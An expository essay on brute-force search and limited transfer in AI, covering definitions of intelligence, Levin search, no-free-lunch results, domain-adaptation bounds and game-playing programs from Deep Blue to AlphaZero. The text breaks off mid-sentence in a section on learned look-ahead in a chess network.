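# Brute-force search and limited cross-domain transfer as limits on AI systems

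## Brute-force search, transfer, and why they are discussed together

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often complain that AI systems succeed by brute force, trying a huge number of possibilities and keeping whatever works, and that what a system learns on one kind of problem helps it little with another. The usual example of both is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined millions of positions every second and could do nothing except play chess. A person who learns chess can apply some of it to other games. Beginners soon learn the fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once so that the opponent can save only one, and once they understand it, they can win at tic-tac-toe in the same way, by making two threatening lines with a single mark. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were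 changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

### Search

A search space is the set of all solutions, moves or programs that one could try on a problem. For a bicycle lock with four dials, it is the 10,000 settings from 0000 to 9999. Brute-force search means trying many of these candidates with little or no knowledge of which are promising. Its purest form is full enumeration. A thief who starts at 0000 and counts upward needs about 5,000 tries on average to open the lock.

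Most searches can use more information than this. A heuristic is a rule or learned estimate for deciding which candidates to try first and which to skip. If the thief guesses that the owner chose a birth year, he tries about a hundred settings first, and if he is right, he opens the lock after about fifty tries on average. A verifier is a procedure that automatically checks whether a candidate is correct. Here the lock is the verifier, because it opens only at the correct setting. If a badly made lock also clicks whenever a single dial reaches the right digit, the thief can search each of the four dials separately, which takes at most forty tries instead of 10,000.

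All three thieves try settings until the lock opens, but they differ in how much they know beforehand or can find out along the way, so "brute force" is a matter of degree. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation is at the blind end of the scale. Even Deep Blue was some distance from that end, since it scored positions with rules that chess experts had helped to write.

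The size of the search space is a poor guide to where a search falls on this scale. For example, there are 2^10,000,000 strings of ten million binary digits, and only two of them repeat a single digit throughout. A blind search with a yes-or-no verifier would in practice never find either one, but a programmer who sees the pattern can print one with a single line of code. Calling a search brute force is therefore a claim about how little the searcher knew, which a large number of candidates does not establish by itself.

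### Transfer

Transfer is better or faster performance on one task because of what the learner picked up on another. Near transfer links tasks that closely resemble each other, such as chess and a chess variant on a larger board. Far transfer links tasks that share only something abstract, as chess and planning a building project might. There is no agreed line between near and far, and the fork in tic-tac-toe falls somewhere in the middle. Negative transfer is worse performance on a task because the learner wrongly applies something from elsewhere. For example, a trained chess player's habit of protecting pieces is wrong for losing chess, where the first player to run out of pieces wins.

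François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes degrees of generalization, which it defines as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. The exhaustive tic-tac-toe program has none, because nothing in the game can be new to it. An image classifier that tells unfamiliar cats from unfamiliar dogs has local generalization, since it handles new examples of a known task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have broad generalization. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones, and in 2019 Chollet credited it to humans and possibly some other animals. In his view, machine learning had been concerned with local generalization since the 1950s.

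He also asked who a situation is new to. A task may be new to a program but familiar to its developers, who can build their knowledge into the program. If an engineer notices that two problems are alike and writes the answer to the old one into a program for the new one, the engineer has done the transfer, not the program.

People who discuss transfer in AI often conflate three separable abilities. The first is knowing many domains, like a person who has studied law and chemistry from separate textbooks. The second is carrying a skill from one domain to another, as when a chess player learns to ask what the opponent will do next and negotiates better as a result. The third is reusing a particular solution, as when a programmer copies a sorting routine from last year's project into this year's.

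Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others. A learner with high marks in fifty subjects may have studied each one separately. To show that a skill carries over, an experimenter must compare two learners on a second task who are alike except that only one of them practised the first. Reusing a solution requires no general skill, only a memory and some way of recognizing that the old answer fits the new problem, though that recognition may be the hard part.

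### Why poor transfer means more search

Whatever a system does not carry over from earlier problems, it must search for again. Chollet's paper contains a formula that makes the link fairly exact. He defined the generalization difficulty from task 1 to task 2 as

H(solution 2 | solution 1) / H(solution 2)

The denominator is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that solves task 2 to some chosen standard. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when given the solution to task 1 as input. A ratio of 0 means the solution to task 1 already contains everything needed for task 2, and a ratio of 1 means it doesn't help.

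Suppose the shortest solution to the new task is 40 bits long. A blind search through all programs of that length would have up to 2^40 candidates to check, a little over a trillion. If the earlier solution supplies half of the information, 20 bits remain, and the search shrinks to about a million candidates, a million-fold reduction. This figure is an ideal because the formula measures the information the old solution contains, and a system may fail to use any of it.

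Search can also make transfer unnecessary. When search takes little compute and a reliable verifier exists, a system can solve every problem from scratch, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether it reused anything it had learned before. The two limits are worth discussing together because a high score can come from either transferred skill or extensive search. Since search can solve problems without transfer, relying on it heavily is not obviously a defect. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use ever more computation, including search, win in the long run.

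### Three definitions of intelligence

Whether either limit counts as a lack of intelligence depends on what one takes intelligence to be. Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

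The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. No algorithm can compute K in general, so the formula works as a definition but can't be used as a test.

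Narrow agents score low on this measure. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess and very little in every other environment, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter ranked it below an almost trivial learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, chooses the best entry 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. That learner does badly at nearly everything, but it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

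Heavy computation, on the other hand, does not lower an agent's score. Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in the definition but rejected the idea: a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. They did want slow learning to count against an agent, and remarked that blindly trying a vast number of solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence. But the penalty applies only to trials the agent carries out in the environment, not to those it runs internally. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that exhaustively searches all possible future interactions before each action, which no computer could do.

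Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization in a post of 28 October 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes his proposal as dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. Optimization power is success in steering events toward preferred outcomes, measured in bits. A result that only one in 2^40 possible outcomes could match or beat represents 40 bits.

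On this definition, both limits are failings. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, which could only play chess, to a bee, which builds hives but not dams. Natural selection has produced bees, beavers and much else across very different domains, but only by running enormous numbers of real experiments, where an engineer would have ruled out most of the options by thinking about them.

Dividing bits by operations gives only a rough measure, as Yudkowsky conceded when the economist Robin Hanson objected to it. If one system achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both score 40 bits per trillion operations. Yet a blind guesser would need about a trillion times as many guesses to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, so the second system has achieved far more. The idea works better as a ranking, in which the more intelligent of two systems with the same resources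 is the one that gets rarer results across more domains.

Chollet's definition concerns learning. He equated intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks, and gave a formula in which each task contributes, roughly,

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information that a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives in practice. On this view, the problem is skill that comes from what developers supply, either built-in knowledge, as in Deep Blue, or data. Chollet's example of skill from data is a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and returns the action stored with it. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still fail in situations even slightly outside its data. It lacks what is usually called sample efficiency,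 which is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A related measure for unfamiliar games, action efficiency, is how few moves a player needs to solve the game, compared with people.

Chollet's formula has no term for computation, though he listed computing, time and energy among the quantities that others might want to add. A program that learned a new task from three examples by checking a billion candidate rules against them could therefore score very well. But he built his practical tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, to resist brute force as well as memorization.

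Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one, and others have questioned how well it captures the concept. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

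These differences matter for a system that solves new problems in many fields by trying a million candidates for each one. It would score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure if it tested the candidates internally. It would score lower on Yudkowsky's because it tried so many. Its score on Chollet's would depend on how much data and built-in knowledge it had needed beforehand.

### How a present-day model is made

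This dispute arises over current language models because their developers combine learning with search. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through it. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the one that follows more probable. The resulting base model has learned patterns from law, chemistry, chess and most other subjects people write about, so its breadth alone does little to show whether skill in one subject helps with another.

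The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. When a verifier does the scoring, by running a program against tests or comparing a number with the known answer, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is large-scale trial and error, but the successes have a lasting effect on the parameters.

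More trying can follow once training is over. Test-time compute is computation spent while answering. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning, abandon approaches that fail, or make many separate attempts. Researchers describe the last of these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

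If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct answer about 63 percent of the time. A verifier, either a person or a program, still has to identify it.

A model that finds a correct answer in a hundred attempts is relying on a very strong heuristic it acquired in training, not on brute force. If it chooses among 50,000 word fragments at each step, there are about 10^470 possible answers a hundred fragments long, and almost all of them are gibberish. However, what the model works out while answering usually doesn't change its parameters. Unless the harness (the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions) saves the result, the model has to find it again in the next session.

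Deep Blue's reliance on heavy search and its poor transfer were both obvious. These limits are harder to see in the strongest systems of 2026, and the question is whether they are permanent, shrinking as the systems improve, or already gone.

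## What theory says about the cost of search and the value of reuse

Searching takes more computation as plans get longer because each step multiplies the number of possible sequences. With b options at each step, a plan of d steps has b^d possible sequences. In chess, b averages about 35, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 35^8 sequences, or about 2.25 trillion. A ninth move multiplies that total by 35, so a computer 35 times as fast can search only one move further in the same time.

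### Skipping branches without changing the answer

A program can skip much of this work and still give exactly the answer a full search would give. Suppose a player has worked out that one move guarantees her at least an even position. She then considers another move and sees that her opponent could reply by capturing her queen and lose nothing in return. She can reject that move without examining the other 34 replies, because it is already worse than the first. Alpha-beta pruning, which several computer scientists invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s, applies this reasoning at every point in the tree of possible moves.

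The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always starts with the strongest, it must consider all 35 options for one side but only one refutation by the other, so the tree grows by a factor of 35 every two moves instead of every move. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, cite Knuth and Moore's formula for the smallest possible number of final positions:

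b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in one term and down in the other. For b = 35 and d = 8, the formula gives 3,001,249, so the program examines about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. With the worst possible ordering, it examines all 2.25 trillion.

Real programs came fairly close to the best case even in 1994. Plaat and colleagues measured three tournament programs, for chess, Othello and checkers. At positions where a refutation existed and the program had searched deeply, the first move it tried was good enough more than 90 percent of the time. Near the ends of the lines, where most of the positions are, this rate was roughly 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello. The programs ordered moves using the results of shallower searches they had just finished and heuristics such as trying moves that had worked elsewhere in the tree.

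They also stored positions they had already evaluated, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In chess, this cut the smallest possible search tree to about a quarter of its size at a depth of nine moves. This is reuse on a very small scale, within a single search. None of these savings stops the work from growing exponentially with depth. Even perfect ordering only lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

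### Guessing, and checking along the way

For many problems, a searcher produces candidates at random and tests them. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. This formula, known as pass@k for language models, applies to any such search. With p = 1 in 10,000, an even chance of success takes about 6,900 tries and a 99 percent chance takes about 46,000. Keeping a list of failures to avoid repeats reduces the number of tries for an even chance only to 5,000, as for a thief working through the 10,000 settings of a bicycle lock.

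Worse, the probability p that an attempt succeeds usually shrinks exponentially as solutions get longer. If a solution has ten steps and the searcher gets each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^10, so success takes 1,024 attempts on average. But if a verifier can check every step, the searcher repeats only the step that failed. Each step then takes two tries on average, so all ten steps take 20 tries.

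Even a skilled searcher needs far more tries on a long problem if it can check only the final answer than if it can check every step. A searcher that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and checks only the final answer needs, on average, about three full attempts to solve a ten-step problem, but about 38,000 to solve a hundred-step problem. If it can check every step, the hundred-step problem takes about 111 tries at individual steps.

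However, such checks are often unavailable. In a mathematical proof, it may be easy to confirm that a step is valid but very hard to tell whether it leads toward the theorem. A verifier that checks only validity will accept a long series of correct but useless steps.

### Searching through all programs

One can also search for a program that produces the answer, rather than for the answer itself. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way to do this for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. His method is almost pure brute force, yet in one sense it is close to optimal. Levin later recalled that the idea came from work by Kolmogorov, who had used a universal computer to define the information content of an object.

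The method gives every possible program a share of the computing time, with shorter programs getting more. A program of length l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l). The search starts with a small time budget, runs each program for its share, checks any output, and doubles the budget if nothing has worked. A program that is l bits long and solves the problem in t steps will finish once the total reaches roughly

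2^l × t

Levin's search gives a program of l bits about 1/2^l of the total time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets about a millionth of the time, so the search reaches its answer after about a billion steps, or a few billion with the restarts. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so apart from the time needed to check answers, Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than any other method, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

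Because of the constant factor, the search may be extremely slow even when a program of about ten bytes would solve the problem quickly, as Trevisan (2010) points out in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*. Ten bytes are 80 bits, and there are 2^80, or about a trillion trillion, possible strings of that length.

### Storing solutions to shorten the next search

Levin's search starts from scratch on every task. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) extends it to a series of tasks, so that the solution to one can speed up the search for the next. The solver permanently stores each successful program it finds. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on new programs, which may call, copy or edit any stored program.

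Spending half the time on fresh programs limits the harm when earlier solutions are useless. Schmidhuber calculates that the solver is at most about eight times slower than an ideal searcher with the same starting assumptions and stored programs. Splitting the time in half, doubling the time budget and resetting the computer's memory between trials each slow the search by at most a factor of two, which together gives the factor of eight.

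When the earlier solutions are useful, the gain can be far larger than a factor of eight. Suppose a new problem needs a 40-bit program if the solver starts from scratch, but a stored routine already solves most of it. With about a thousand stored routines, specifying the right one takes 10 bits, and specifying how to apply it takes perhaps 2 more. The solver now searches for 12 bits instead of 40, so if running times are similar, the search is 2^28 (about 268 million) times shorter.

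By the same arithmetic, reusing a routine saves less search as the number of stored routines grows. With a million stored routines, specifying one takes 20 bits, and the saving falls from 2^28 to 2^18, or about 262,000. Schmidhuber expected that useful code would become harder to find as old solutions accumulated, and that much of what the solver stored would eventually concern how to use the rest.

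He also tested the method on a personal computer. In about seven hours, the solver learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30. It then tackled the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks and ran it for up to 30 disks, the last of which takes over a billion moves. Both tasks call for recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller case. The Hanoi program began by raising the probability of instructions in the earlier solution, which made the rest of the search about a thousand times faster.

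This is transfer in a strict sense, since the stored solution shortened the search, but Schmidhuber had chosen a helpful order for the two tasks. He noted that a badly chosen series of easier tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. He also calculated that if he had used hindsight to restrict the language to the seven instructions that mattered, the solver could have handled ten disks in under an hour without learning from any earlier task.

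### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem on a finite search space. More exactly, if every way of assigning scores to the candidates is equally likely, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same chance of obtaining any given series of scores after the same number of tests. This result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, seems to rule out any method that is good at problems in general.

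An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. Whichever box a player opens first, it contains a 1 in four of the eight cases. Whatever she finds, the next box she opens contains a 1 in half of the remaining cases. No strategy for choosing boxes can help, because the contents of one box don't depend on the contents of another.

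The theorem holds because it assumes that every assignment is equally likely, which is a very strange assumption about the world. Almost all possible assignments are patternless, so averaging over all of them mostly means averaging over noise. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of binary digits has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Schmidhuber argued that this makes the theorem's scope quite narrow, because successive real problems tend to be closely related. Teachers set exercises that build on one another, and engineers usually improve a design by changing one part and keeping the rest. He also noted that one cannot define a uniform distribution over infinitely many problems. Levin's search is a general method that exploits structure by favoring problems with short solutions.

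The theorem rules out solvers that need no assumptions, and this reply seems right to me in substance only if the theorem is read that way.

A general solver must assume some kind of regularity, and it does worse where that assumption is wrong. The theorem does not determine how much regularity two particular tasks share.

### When transfer must fail

Shai Ben-David and co-authors gave a partial answer in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). They considered a classifier, a rule h that sorts inputs into two classes, which a learner trains on a source domain S and then uses unchanged on a target domain T. Their bound on its error in the target domain is

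ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

For example, a company might train a spam filter on office mail, and an employee might then use it on family mail. The term ε_S(h) is the filter's error rate on office mail.

The term ½ d(S, T) measures how different office mail and family mail are for filters of this type. Two filters that the training method could have produced may disagree more often on one kind of mail than on the other, and the term is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all pairs of such filters. It is large if, say, family mail is full of holiday photographs that never appear at the office, because two filters can agree on all office mail and still classify the photographs in opposite ways.

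The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two kinds of mail that any single filter can achieve. It is small when one rule can handle both. If the three terms are 5, 10 and 3 percent, the filter will misjudge at most 18 percent of family mail.

A large gap between the domains does not prove that transfer will fail. It only removes the guarantee. The definition of λ, however, also gives a lower limit. No available classifier has a combined error below λ, so

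ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h)

For example, imagine a classifier that labels moves as good or bad from the position alone. Suppose for simplicity that every good move in ordinary chess is bad in losing chess, and vice versa. If the same positions come up in both games, any such classifier's error rates in the two games add up to 100 percent. One that is wrong 5 percent of the time in chess must be wrong 95 percent of the time in losing chess, and practice that improves it at chess makes it worse at losing chess.

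Telling the classifier which game it is looking at can reduce λ to zero, because a single rule can then be right in both games, but it also raises the difference between the domains to its maximum. Rules that agree on everything marked "chess" may disagree on everything marked "losing chess", so the bound guarantees nothing. The classifier's success then depends on information from outside the chess examples, such as some practice at the new game or an understanding of its rules. The bound also leaves out a common and valuable form of transfer, in which a learner keeps training on the new task but needs less practice than if it started from scratch.

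### Does training favor a general method?

A structured world allows general problem-solving methods, but training might still produce a collection of narrow ones. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a self-described exploratory and unconfident essay, contrasts these possibilities. If general ability comes mostly from one method, improving it in one domain improves it in others, but if it consists of many narrow methods joined together, each new domain needs its own learning. The essay's evidence from the human brain is mixed. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognize faces but still able to tell objects apart, which suggests specialized machinery. In people born blind, though, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests more general machinery.

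Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. One argument for expecting networks to learn a general method is that training favors compact solutions, and a procedure that searches for good actions is more compact than a long list of what to do in each situation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) rejects this argument.

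Vendrov objected that the shortest program is often very inefficient to run. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it until it is in order, which takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their time is expensive. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training favors the parameters that use it best. Computation used to compare candidates can't be used to produce a better direct response, so he expected training to produce something more like a bundle of heuristics. He allowed for exceptions where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes.

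John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that this view of search is too narrow. People rarely make up whole plans and throw out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that her calendar is nearly full and that there are stores everywhere, so she rules out most plans without considering them by first finding a free hour and then picking whichever store is nearby.

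He argued that a general method can produce heuristics of this kind. The solver drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide to the original. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit. The solver can use the length of that line as a heuristic by first exploring the paths that end closest to the exit. The same method produces different heuristics for different problems, so a solver doesn't need a separate store of heuristics for every task.

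Wentworth added that such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with most road trips, wherever they start and end. Solving a problem also tends to involve solving smaller problems of the same type, as when a driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle first plans a route to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any goal can handle all of these smaller problems, and he expected training on varied tasks to favor it.

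In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general heuristic generators was a strong argument for expecting efficient search inside trained networks. But he thought that solving subproblems with the same procedure would help mainly in networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the then-dominant transformer design did not do. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because he believed that training favors small parameter values, which need not amount to a short program. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suspected that favoring small parameter values might be nearly equivalent to favoring short programs.

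Part of the dispute was over the word "search". Vendrov meant evaluating many candidates, while Wentworth meant any procedure that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan. Both agreed that blindly proposing whole plans is inefficient. One of Vendrov's premises has also weakened since 2022, because a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can reread its intermediate results and is no longer limited to a fixed amount of computation per answer. Experiments will have to determine whether trained networks contain search, and some have examined game-playing networks.

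### Costs that knowledge can and cannot remove

Some searches take many guesses however good the searcher is. If someone chooses a 40-bit key at random and a lock reveals only whether a guess is right, any ordinary computer needs about 550 billion guesses on average. Intelligence doesn't help, because the key has no pattern to find. A quantum computer could reduce the number to roughly its square root, but no further.

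A less absolute limit applies to problems that do have structure. Trevisan showed that no version of Levin's search can avoid an exponential slowdown for longer programs unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false, though nobody has proved it.

He argues that if some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, then a fairly short program solves it, namely one with that choice already written into it. A universal search whose running time grew only modestly with the length of the program it was looking for would find that program quickly for every such formula. A fast method for these formulas would in turn give a fast method for all the other problems.

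In *Efficiency Theory*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, and inferred that a proof that P and NP differ would establish an upper limit on intelligence. That limit would apply only to the hardest cases as problems grow without end, and a system could still solve nearly all the cases that people care about.

Faster hardware helps little when search time grows exponentially with program length, since each doubling of speed lets a search find only one more unknown bit in the same time. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit, might find 200 additional bits of a program within a minute if the program took 10^20 steps to run. He estimated that it would fail to find 300 bits even over the coming centuries.

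Knowledge can reduce the number of unknown bits. Good move ordering, checks on intermediate steps, stored routines and heuristics from simplified problems all do this, and each bit they supply halves the search. Even the 40-bit key would take at most 41 guesses to find if the lock also showed whether each guess was too high or too low.

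## How game-playing programs traded search for learned knowledge

Deep Blue searched an average of 200 million chess positions per second on 480 special-purpose chips, according to slides from the Hot Chips conference on processors. The slides also describe a plan to build in every rule from chess books for judging a position. Chess programs kept relying on fast search and handwritten rules for the next two decades. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published programs that examined far fewer positions and played better, because they used a neural network to choose which positions to examine.

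### Tree search with a network as guide

DeepMind first developed this method for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody had written successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

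AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. The other is a value, which estimates who will win. The program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of three steps, which they call a simulation:

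1. The program starts at the current position and follows the tree downward, always choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has already examined beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier simulations that chose it.
2. When the program reaches a position that it has not examined yet, it runs the network on it once and adds it to the tree.
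3. It goes back up the path, adds 1 to N for every move along the way and updates each average Q.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability P of 0.6 and another 0.1, and that the bonus U is P / (1 + N), where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and untried moves start with an average value Q of 0. The search starts with the first move because its bonus is 0.6, against 0.1 for the second. After eleven simulations, the first move's bonus has fallen to 0.05. If the positions beyond it have an average value of only 0.04, its total is 0.09, and the search turns to the second move, whose total is still 0.1.

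During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In competitive play, it chose the move it had simulated most often. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method does not guarantee the same answer as a full search. If the network assigns a strong move a tiny probability, the search may never explore it.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributed. They used Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75 percent of games. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185. If the Elo formula held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 used search and was rated 3,144,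 only slightly higher than the network alone.

The network learns from the searches. For each position in a self-play game, training brings its move probabilities closer to the share of simulations each move received, and its value estimate closer to the game's final result. The rules of Go determine who won, so they are a perfect verifier. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training examples.

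Much of the search therefore happens before the program plays an opponent. In its first three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Assuming about 200 moves per game, the training run took some 1.6 trillion simulations. Deep Blue could search that many positions in a little over two hours, but AlphaGo Zero had to run a large neural network for each simulation.

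AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, also learned chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while the leading conventional program, Stockfish, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that the match settings had weakened Stockfish, but in a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

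The saving in computation was smaller than these counts suggest. AlphaZero ran on four chips designed for neural networks and did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish. But its search was clearly better informed, since it found better moves after examining about one position for every 900 that Stockfish examined.

### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the extent to which training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had saved copies of them play on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

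For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. A player that searched 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much. The search could shrink no further than a single position, at which point the network no longer looks ahead.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation during training, and was surprised that the two were so easy to exchange. Jones's explanation is that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. A developer also pays for training once but for search at every move, so training becomes better value the more games a program plays.

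Even with training, the computation needed for perfect play grew exponentially with board size, rising about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Playing strength rose smoothly with computation, without the jumps that might have indicated a sudden insight.

A Hex program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noted that the same thing happens if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex program collects a pool of strategies, and the program with the larger pool tends to have the better strategy. Training would then itself resemble trying a large number of strategies. But Jones thought the match might be a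 coincidence.

The 15-to-10 exchange rate comes only from Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros on Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength also rose steadily with training computation.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without explicit search. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. Computing the resulting 15.3 billion ratings one at a time would have taken about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these ratings. To choose a move, the program has the network rate each legal move once and plays the one rated highest.

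In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

The program did much worse against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299. In a tournament, it finished more than 400 points behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, a gap that implies it would score less than a tenth of the points in games between the two. It used learned knowledge instead of search during play, but that knowledge came from billions of earlier Stockfish searches.

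Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same method, with and without a search of 400 simulations per move. The table shows these results alongside those for AlphaGo Zero. Go and chess ratings use different scales, so they can be compared only within the same game.

| Program | Game | Network alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
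| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,418 | 2,858 |

For chess, the middle column shows the stronger of two methods of playing without tree search. The program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. Search added more than 400 points to each chess program. But Leela's network alone came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so better learned knowledge nearly made up for the lack of 400 search simulations. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs differ in training and inputs as well as in search.

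### Search inside the network

A network that plays well without a search program may have learned very good heuristics, or it may carry out some kind of search in its own layers. Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about whether training would favor heuristics or search. Researchers have since looked for signs of search inside two game-playing networks.

Erik Jenner and co-authors studied Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. The network stores a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was often unusually large for the square the player would move to after the opponent's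 reply.

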